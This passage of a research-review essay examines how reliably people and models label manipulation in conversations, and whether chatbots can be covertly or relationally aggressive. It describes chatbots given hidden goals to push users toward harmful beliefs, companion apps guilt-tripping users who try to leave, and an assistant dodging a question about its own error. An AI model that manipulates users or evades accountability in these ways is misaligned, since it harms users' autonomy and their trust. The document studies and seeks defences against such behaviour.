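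| LegalCon (2025) | 1,063 courtroom conversations | Yes or no, the main manipulator, and a different list of 11 techniques | κ = 0.68 for yes or no, α = 0.41 for techniques |
| ReaMent (2025) | 5,000 conversations from web videos | Yes or no | κ = 0.52 |

#### The reality show

Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, used three-person conversations from *Survivor*, a competition in which contestants vote each other out. They gave a language model the name and definition of a technique and told it to extract conversations containing that technique, which made their search more circular than the one for film dialogues. Five students then labelled each conversation.

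The resulting kappa of 0.429 is the closest available measure of chance-corrected agreement on the techniques based on Simon's list. But it also includes the decision that a conversation is not manipulative, which the students found easier. Fleiss' kappa is designed for one label per item, while the students could give several.

Khanna and colleagues also report agreement for each technique, apparently as the average number of students, out of five, who chose the winning label.

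| Label | Average agreement (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Non-manipulative | 3.02 |
| Brandishing anger | 2.77 |
| Persuasion or seduction | 2.60 |
| Playing the servant | 2.50 |
| Playing the victim | 2.30 |
| Intimidation | 2.30 |
| Shaming or belittlement | 2.22 |
| Evasion | 2.00 |
| Rationalization | 2.00 |
| Denial | 1.90 |
| Accusation | 1.80 |
| Feigning innocence | 1.78 |

The official label was the one with the most votes, so two votes out of five could be enough. Each technique has only 9 to 12 conversations, so small differences between techniques mean little. Still, the three labels with the lowest agreement all depend on what happened before the conversation: whether the speaker did something, whose fault it was, or whether it was an accident. Anger is easier to recognise from the words. Playing the servant is an exception, because it depends on a hidden motive but had fairly high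 agreement.

In one sample conversation, two contestants call a third bossy, and the third replies, "I was just trying to help." The official labels include feigning innocence and playing the servant. If the contestant really was trying to help, both labels are wrong. *Survivor* also shows private interviews in which contestants describe their plans, so researchers could compare what contestants said to each other with what they told the camera.

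#### The courtroom

In *CLAIM*, Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues (2025) wrote their own list from legal and psychological research, without crediting Simon. The list has separate labels for guilt-tripping, minimization and deflection. The conversations come from US courts, including the Supreme Court, and from television shows such as *The People's Court*. The four researchers did the labelling themselves, partly using suggestions from language models, and measured agreement on 100 conversations.

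Their alpha of 0.41 for techniques suggests that restoring the missing labels isn't enough to make people agree. The definitions are part of the difficulty. Someone is playing the victim only if "in reality they are not a victim", but the court is often trying to decide who wronged whom. The list also includes persuasion through reasoning, which lawyers do as part of their job.

#### Web videos

Gao, Li and colleagues (*Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, 2025) built the ReaMent dataset from everyday speech in web videos. They labeled each conversation only as manipulative or not. They used a language model and the key phrases from *MentalManip* to search 102,000 conversations, and added a random sample of those the search had not flagged, which makes the dataset less dependent on popular ideas about manipulation.

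Gao and colleagues accepted only annotators who matched at least 85% of the answers on 100 film dialogues from the earlier dataset. This test removes careless annotators, but it also favours those who share the Dartmouth students' idea of manipulation. Even so, kappa was only 0.52. As with the film dialogues, this figure covers only what was left after filtering, here 5,000 of 9,401 candidate conversations.

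### How well models apply the labels

In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo had a precision of 5.6% on "playing the victim", so it was wrong about 17 of every 18 times it used the label. It found 87.5% of the real cases, mainly because it used the label so often. Its precision was 47% for shaming and 78% for persuasion or seduction. Some of its errors may have been reasonable readings, because a technique counted as present only if at least two of the three students who labeled the conversations had chosen it.

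Later attempts to label techniques also had poor results. In the courtroom study, Sheshanarayana and colleagues trained a small model on their own labels, and it reached an F1 of only 0.24. Khanna and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the film dialogues, but their figures conflict. They report an overall recall of 0.62 with a simple prompt, yet recall for the individual techniques was never above 0.10.

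Gao and colleagues tested newer models on the easier question of whether a film dialogue was manipulative at all. The last column is derived from their published scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Manipulative dialogues it flagged | Other dialogues it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 72.6% | 96% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.9% | 99% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.6% | 92% | 64% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 69.1% | 100% | 100% |

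These 2025 models were only slightly more accurate than labeling every dialogue manipulative. GPT-4 Turbo had flagged about 35% of the non-manipulative dialogues, so the newer models gave more false alarms, though the teams may have used different prompts. Stronger models have since replaced all of these.

The same models made the opposite error on courtroom conversations. GPT-5 Chat flagged only 46% of the manipulative conversations and about 5% of the non-manipulative ones. Different labelling standards could explain why a model's results differed so much between the two datasets, even if it applied the same standard to both.

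A high rate of false alarms is a bigger problem when manipulation is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 conversations are manipulative and a model has the same error rates as GPT-5 Chat had on film dialogues. It would correctly flag 48 conversations and wrongly flag 760, so only about 6% of its warnings would be right. It would probably do better in practice, because even the film dialogues without manipulation had looked suspicious enough to be selected.

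#### Labels and changes of belief

A label could still be useful if it predicted how a conversation affects people. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested this with 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conditions, the model had a hidden goal, such as making the user depend on it. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

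The researchers then had GPT-4o judge the transcripts using the prompts from the film and courtroom studies. Its verdicts had essentially no correlation with how far people's beliefs had moved (−0.02 and 0.04). A rating of how persuasive the chatbot was correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.14. When GPT-4o instead predicted each person's new rating, its predicted changes correlated at 0.46 with the real ones.

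Shen and colleagues tested a model's use of the labels, and careful human labellers might do better. A label can also be correct when nobody's belief changes, because a failed attempt at manipulation is still manipulation. But a company would learn almost nothing from such labels about which conversations most influenced its users.

### Why the companion-app coders agreed

The two coders who studied companion apps' replies to goodbyes agreed almost perfectly, but their task was much easier than the Dartmouth students'. Every reply answered the same kind of message, so the coders always knew what the user wanted and what a normal answer would be. They also created their categories after reading the replies, and several describe visible behaviour, such as ignoring the goodbye. The Dartmouth students had to judge people's motives in scenes from hundreds of different films, using categories that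 Simon had drawn up for his readers.

Agreement between coders also varied with the categories used within a single research team. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between people and a manipulative chatbot. They developed 16 categories of user response, such as asking for sources or refusing a suggestion, largely from the conversations. Three coders then labelled 20 conversations with an alpha of 0.82. In a pilot, two of the researchers had labelled 100 of the chatbot's replies using an existing list of manipulative tactics, and kappa was only 0.35 to 0.49. Practice may explain part of the gap, because the three coders had first worked through 30 conversations together.

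Agreement alone doesn't make categories correct, but these results suggest a better way to build a codebook for chatbots. Researchers would choose one situation, such as a user pointing out an error, read several hundred replies, and describe what the chatbot does before deciding whether to call any of it manipulation.

### Naming tactics as a chatbot uses them

Labels may help people even if researchers can't yet apply them reliably. A name for a tactic can give someone with a vague suspicion something specific to look for. One person who tried an early version of the DISARM interface described such a suspicion about a chatbot: "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

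Smith and colleagues tested the final interface on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and, like the models in CogManip, had instructions to pursue a hidden goal. It tried to move people towards a belief that could harm them, for instance about overwork or trusting companies with their data. Everyone sent it seven to ten messages. After the third reply, 238 randomly chosen people saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw a tag under each manipulative reply naming the kind of pressure it used. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant words, named the tactic, and explained how it might work and what goal it might serve.

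People without the interface moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale. Those with the interface moved 3.3 points, 78% less. They also rated the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable, and were less inclined to follow its advice. They challenged its motives in only 4.6% of their messages, but argued with what it had said in 28.4%. Perhaps knowing about a tactic mainly encouraged people to examine the advice more carefully.

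The experiment's 17 tactics, which include flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority, come from a taxonomy that Shen and colleagues based on philosophy and information ethics, not from Simon's list. The result therefore supports naming tactics in general, but it doesn't validate Simon's categories or the 11 labels derived from them.

The labels were also unusually accurate because the chatbot planned which tactic to use, if any, before each reply, and the interface displayed that plan. Smith and colleagues had first tried using a language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, but its agreement with the two human labellers was close to chance (kappa of 0.01 to 0.11). Someone using an ordinary chatbot would have to rely on such a model unless the company shared the chatbot's instructions and plans.

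It is also unclear whether the tactic names made the difference. The interface also warned people that the chatbot could be manipulative and told them what its hidden goal might be, and either alone could have made them suspicious. Some people may also have reported a smaller change of opinion because they didn't want to look gullible after so many warnings. Comparing the full interface with a general warning, and with tactic names assigned at random, would help separate these explanations.

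Everyone in the experiment talked to the manipulative chatbot, so Smith and colleagues didn't test false alarms on an honest one. Warnings might make people reject good advice as readily as bad advice. If a chatbot truthfully told someone that a mole needed urgent attention, a tag reading "emotional pressure" could harm them. Researchers could measure this risk by showing the same tags to people receiving sound advice and counting how many ignore it.

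The study gives some hint that suspicion of one chatbot can spread to others. At the end, the researchers told both groups that the chatbot had been manipulating them and asked whether AI assistants in general have their users' best interests at heart. Among people who had used the interface, the average rating had fallen from 4.61 to 4.18 on a seven-point scale. In the other group it had barely changed, from 4.60 to 4.54.

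## Whether a chatbot can be covertly or relationally aggressive

A companion app that answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" is using the words of a guilt trip. Someone who wants to call it covertly aggressive could argue like this:

1. Covert aggression is a concealed attempt to win or to control someone.
2. Some chatbot replies match the tactics on Simon's list in their wording.
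3. Words that match a tactic are evidence of such an attempt.
4. So the chatbots that produce these replies are covertly aggressive.

The first premise is Simon's own definition, though he loosens it when he tells readers to judge actions, not intentions. Guilt trips also don't fit neatly under concealment, because people often notice them and give way anyway. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat covertness as a good proxy for manipulation in general, but give guilt trips as a classic case where relying on it backfires. "I need you" openly asks the user to stay. The reply may hide that the app doesn't need anyone, or that its maker earns more from longer chats.

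The audit of companion apps' replies to goodbyes showed that the second premise is true of some of them. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Clinicians have argued for decades about the same inference when the speaker is a person.

### Patients whom clinicians call manipulative

Mental health staff often describe patients with borderline personality disorder as manipulative, though manipulativeness is not one of the diagnostic criteria. The disorder involves intense, unstable emotions and relationships, and many patients harm themselves. In *Exploring Registered Psychiatric Nurses' Responses towards Service Users*, a nurse called Jane said that these patients were "manipulating you" and always seemed to exaggerate their feelings.

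The American psychologist Marsha Linehan developed dialectical behaviour therapy, a widely used treatment for borderline personality disorder. In *Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment of Borderline Personality Disorder* (1993), she objected that staff were inferring what patients intended from how the staff themselves felt, which she called an error in logic. A patient may threaten suicide whenever someone criticizes her, and if the critic always responds by reassuring her, she will make such threats more often. But she may not be trying to change the critic's behaviour, and may not even have noticed the connection. "Function does not prove intention," Linehan wrote. If it did, anyone in pain whose distress moved other people to help would be manipulating them.

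Linehan also thought the label described her patients badly. When they tried to influence someone, they were usually direct and forceful rather than devious, and they rarely described their own intentions as manipulative. A clinician who insists on a hidden intent must assume that the patient is lying or that the intent is unconscious, and Linehan considered the idea of unconscious manipulation circular. Phoenix_Rising, who had often been called manipulative, quoted her argument and agreed with it in *Are People With BPD Manipulative?* (2017), a post on an Australian mental health forum. But Phoenix_Rising also noted that several other people with the diagnosis had described themselves as manipulative.

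Evidence other than self-report can reveal intent, as the advice to Al Gore during the commercial break did, so Linehan went too far when she wrote that only self-report can measure it. Her main point still holds, because that evidence came from outside the answer.

The philosopher Nancy Potter, in *What is manipulative behavior, anyway?* (2006), found that clinicians use the word "manipulative" in widely varying ways, always as a criticism, and that similar behaviour outside the clinic is often not called manipulative. She accepted that some patients with borderline personality disorder may be manipulative but argued that much of their behaviour has a better explanation. She also wanted clinicians to distinguish dysfunctional behaviour from behaviour that is merely wrong. Mislabelling can harm patients, because carers who see them as manipulative have less empathy for them.

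*Affective Instability and Emotion Dysregulation as a Social Impairment* offers one such explanation. Some patients have trouble sensing what other people feel, and what staff call manipulation may be a clumsy attempt to find out. A patient might provoke a nurse to see whether the nurse still cares about her.

For *Dangerous and Severe Personality Disorder* (2002), the psychiatric nurse Len Bowers surveyed and interviewed nurses at England's three high-security hospitals. According to Sugarman's (2004) review, 651 nurses answered the questionnaire, and Bowers sorted manipulation into six kinds. Corrupting, bullying and dividing people are at the instrumental end, where patients' goals are clear and conscious. Conditioning, capitalizing and conning are at the interpersonal end, where the goals are obscure and unconscious. By Linehan's definition, behaviour with no conscious goal isn't manipulation,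 and it is hard to see how anyone could con a nurse without knowing it. The nurses who viewed these patients negatively were mostly those who lacked training or were worn out, so a nurse's complaint may reflect the nurse's own training or exhaustion as much as the patient's behaviour.

Patients can make the same inference about staff. In interviews for *First do no harm* (2025), almost all the clients who had received dialectical behaviour therapy mentioned feeling manipulated by it. One of them, Bea, said that staff had "blackmailed me into so many situations", referring to their use of rewards. If feeling manipulated proved intent, these accounts would prove that the therapists meant to manipulate their clients.

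#### The clinicians' best reply

Some patients plan to mislead staff, and a clinician who refuses to consider it will sometimes be fooled. In *From behind the couch*, the consultant psychiatrist Denman (2009) describes Pamela, a patient who threatened to harm herself and got a hospital bed. Pamela also owed money to drug dealers, who she said were coming for her. If she had asked for a bed to hide from them, the hospital would almost certainly have refused. Denman therefore thinks part of Pamela's behaviour may have been consciously planned.

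Denman separates this from what Pamela did later. She took a few hours' leave to look after her dogs and came back late, apparently intoxicated. Staff thought she was abusing the ward, but she may have sincerely meant to look after the dogs. She also hurt herself while nurses were supposed to be watching her, soon after a long, friendly talk with one of them. The nurses felt used. Denman thinks she was trying to escape their control rather than influence them, since patients conceal self-harm far more often than they reveal it.

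Denman's reasoning about the bed is better than Jane's because it uses facts about Pamela's situation, namely that she had something to gain and that an honest request would have failed. Those facts still don't settle the matter, because someone hiding from drug dealers may also be desperate enough to harm herself. Denman adds that staff tend to use the label when beds are scarce and often stop asking what is wrong once they have applied it.

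Words can still be evidence of a speaker's goal. Suppose that people trying to control their partners say "after everything I've done for you" in 30 quarrels out of 100, and other people say it in 10. Hearing it then triples the odds that the speaker is trying to control someone. For a chatbot, the equivalent ratio could be close to one. A model pursuing the goal of keeping the user might write "please don't leave", but so might a model only continuing a parting scene the way people usually write them. Nobody knows how often each would do so, so for now the third premise is much weaker for chatbots than for people.

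### Whose intent it could be

There are at least four positions on intent. The table shows how each applies to the companion app's plea and to the coding assistant that answered "Did you cause this error?" with "Let's focus on fixing this".

| Position | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | "Let's focus on fixing this" |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression requires intent, and chatbots have none | The wording of a guilt trip, but not a guilt trip | An evasive answer, but not diversion |
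| A system can have intent in a functional sense | Guilt-tripping, if the app changes its approach when pleading fails | Diversion, if the assistant dodges more when the user can't check |
| The intent belongs to the company | The company is guilt-tripping users, if it wanted such replies | The company is diverting users, if it forbade admissions of fault |
| Only effects matter | Objectionable if it harms users, whatever anyone intended | Objectionable if the user never learns what went wrong |

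#### No intent without evidence of a mind

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) sets a demanding standard for words such as "deception". A system must mislead someone while internally representing the facts accurately, and researchers should be cautious with the word unless they have shown both by experiment. This standard puts the burden of proof on anyone who says chatbots have intentions, but it doesn't prove that they lack them.

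That burden is hard to meet. Observers can often predict what a person will do from what the person believes and wants, and they can also infer those beliefs and wants from what the person does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this can be harder with language models than with people or animals. What a model seems to believe can easily change with context, and a model may treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. A companion app that begs a user to stay may be playing a lonely character, as it would in a story.

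#### Intent as adjusting means to an end

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) set a lower standard for intent in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They say a system intends a behaviour if observers can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that they are making no claim about the system's moral status.

They also distinguish intent from incentive. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would increase its reward during training. An app trained to prolong chats has an incentive to plead with users to stay, but it may never learn to do so. It could also plead once by chance, which would not show intent.

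Ashton's definition, which Carroll and colleagues review, requires that the system have alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action will cause that result, and benefit from it. A companion app has other replies available and can detect whether the user keeps typing. Foresight and benefit are harder to establish, because researchers can't easily determine a language model's expectations or goals.

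Carroll and colleagues therefore suggest watching what a system does when circumstances change. If it adapts in ways that maintain or increase its influence on someone, it is probably planning. Researchers could test a companion app this way by scripting some users to ignore guilt but respond to curiosity, and others to do the reverse. An app that was trying to keep users from leaving should switch from guilt ("I need you") to curiosity ("I want to say one more thing") with the first group, and from curiosity to guilt with the second. De Freitas and colleagues recorded only one reply to each goodbye, so their audit can't show whether any app does this.

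Linehan's objection applies here too. Her patient's threats became more common because they worked, and training likewise makes rewarded replies more common. A model can therefore acquire a fixed habit without planning anything. Switching methods within a single conversation would be better evidence of planning, especially in a situation unlike those in training.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes another test, by Ward and colleagues, in which a system counts as acting to bring about an outcome if it would have chosen differently had that outcome been guaranteed. Researchers could tell the app that the chat will continue whatever it replies. If the app then stopped pleading, that would suggest it had been pleading to keep the user. If it continued, the plea would look more like a habit or part of a character. A model might ignore the message or treat it as part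 of a story, so the researchers would need to try many versions of the message.

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes that evaluators rate a whole system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (acting without a prompt), commitment over time, and coherence, then average the five ratings. A companion app that scored 3 for purpose, 1 for foresight, 1 for volition, 3 for commitment and 2 for coherence would average 2.0, which puts it at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4.

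Nobody has validated the scale yet, and Chiappetta and Mahari call its thresholds provisional. The average also doesn't settle the question about the plea, because a system that plans well can still give a vague answer by accident, and a much simpler one could follow an instruction to make users feel guilty. The scale may be more useful to designers, who can lower a system's score by limiting its memory or its freedom to start tasks.

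#### The company's intent

A company's intent is easier to investigate than a chatbot's, because its staff write instructions, set targets and leave records. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and De Freitas and colleagues hypothesized that companies may build manipulative replies into the apps. The business model gives companies an incentive to use guilt, but it doesn't show that anyone decided to do so.

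Instructions would be stronger evidence, since a system prompt can change a model's tactics considerably, as Yue and colleagues found with DeepSeek-V3.2. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking for intent in places such as the designers, the product's purpose and the user. For example, a user who asks a companion app to play a jealous girlfriend has more or less asked it to use guilt trips.

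The difficult case is when the app learned the plea in training without anyone asking for it. Carroll and colleagues still hold the designers responsible for safety. Chiappetta and Mahari worry that the law might hold no one liable, because developers may lack the required state of mind and a chatbot can't bear legal duties.

Carroll and colleagues summarize the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that human manipulators don't need to be aware of an intent to manipulate. It is enough that they pursue an aim while being reckless about how they achieve it. A company that trained its app to prolong chats and never checked how the app did so could meet that description. The case would be stronger against a company that had read an audit of its app and changed nothing.

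#### Judging only the effects

Regulators can often avoid the question of intent. According to Carroll and colleagues, most American state and federal law on deceptive trading doesn't require intent, although courts still treat it as important evidence. *Manipulation and the AI Act* compares a test of foreseeable harm to negligence, where a person can be at fault without intending harm.

Judging replies by their effects changes which ones look worst. In the experiment with the chatbot Jessie, its hint that it had one more thing to say kept people longer than its emotional plea did. If the harm is lost time, the hint was worse, though it matches no tactic on Simon's list. Small losses of time can also add up over months of daily use.

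Deciding what counts as harm is difficult, though. Under one definition, a chatbot harms a person if they would have been better off on balance had it not acted as it did. Ten more minutes of chat might comfort a lonely user but keep someone else from getting enough sleep. Regulators also can't object to all influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it didn't change what students believe.

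An effects test can justify banning guilt appeals in companion apps, but it can't show that they are aggression. Someone who steps on your foot by accident hurts you without attacking you. The coding assistant's vague answer could likewise leave Omar repairing the wrong file. That would be a good reason to fix the assistant even if there was no attempt to mislead him.

### Relational aggression, item by item

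Relational aggression can be quite open, so a chatbot would not have to hide what it was doing. But Skvarc and colleagues define it as behaviour *intended* to damage someone's social standing or relationships, so the problem of whether a chatbot can have intent still applies. A chatbot would also need some way to affect those relationships. The table lists five items from research on children and adults, with what each would mean for a chatbot that talks to one user.

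| Questionnaire item | Counterpart in a one-to-one chat | What researchers would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading rumours to be mean | None, because there is nobody else to tell | False and damaging claims about the user in messages to other people |
| Leaving someone out of activities | None, because there is no group | An assistant with access to a calendar repeatedly dropping one person from invitations, with no instruction or error to explain it |
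| Sharing private information behind someone's back | None, unless the chatbot can contact others | Disclosure of a secret to someone who matters to the user, when the task didn't call for it |
| Trying to get others to dislike a peer | Possible, because the chatbot can criticize the user's friends to the user | Criticism that goes beyond the facts and increases when a friend competes for the user's time |
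| Ignoring someone until they give in | Possible, because the chatbot can turn cold | Coldness that starts when the user refuses something and ends when the user agrees |

The first three items depend on access to other people. An assistant that can send email or manage a group chat has that access, but researchers would have to rule out ordinary errors before calling its behaviour aggressive. For example, it might leave a colleague off an invitation because it has an old address for her. A chatbot might also tell thousands of users the same falsehood about a politician, which could damage the politician's reputation as badly as a rumour does, but the questionnaire item covers spreading rumours "to be mean".

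A chatbot can criticize a user's friends without having access to anyone but the user. Suppose Priya tells her companion app that a friend forgot her birthday, and it replies that the friend has never really valued her. That reply could harm the friendship whatever the reason for it, and the app may be siding with Priya only because users like agreement. To test this, researchers could submit the same complaint twice, adding once that Priya plans to spend the evening with this friend and once that she plans to spend it chatting with the app. If the app criticized the friend much more in the first version, flattery would be a poor explanation.

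Going cold is the easiest of the five to test. The chatbot would ask for something, such as a longer chat or a paid upgrade, and scripted users would accept or refuse in equally friendly words, because a model may answer a curt message curtly. Researchers would then compare how warm the next replies to each group were, since a single short reply after a refusal would be weak evidence. They would also have the users who refused give in, to see whether the warmth came back.

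Users can also experience coldness that isn't aimed at getting anything from them. De Freitas and colleagues recall that when Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users reported grief-like reactions. The companion may have seemed to some of them to withdraw its affection. But users had no demand to give in to, so the questionnaire item doesn't fit. It would fit much better if a company made its companion distant whenever a subscription lapsed and affectionate again after payment, though the company would then be the one getting its way.
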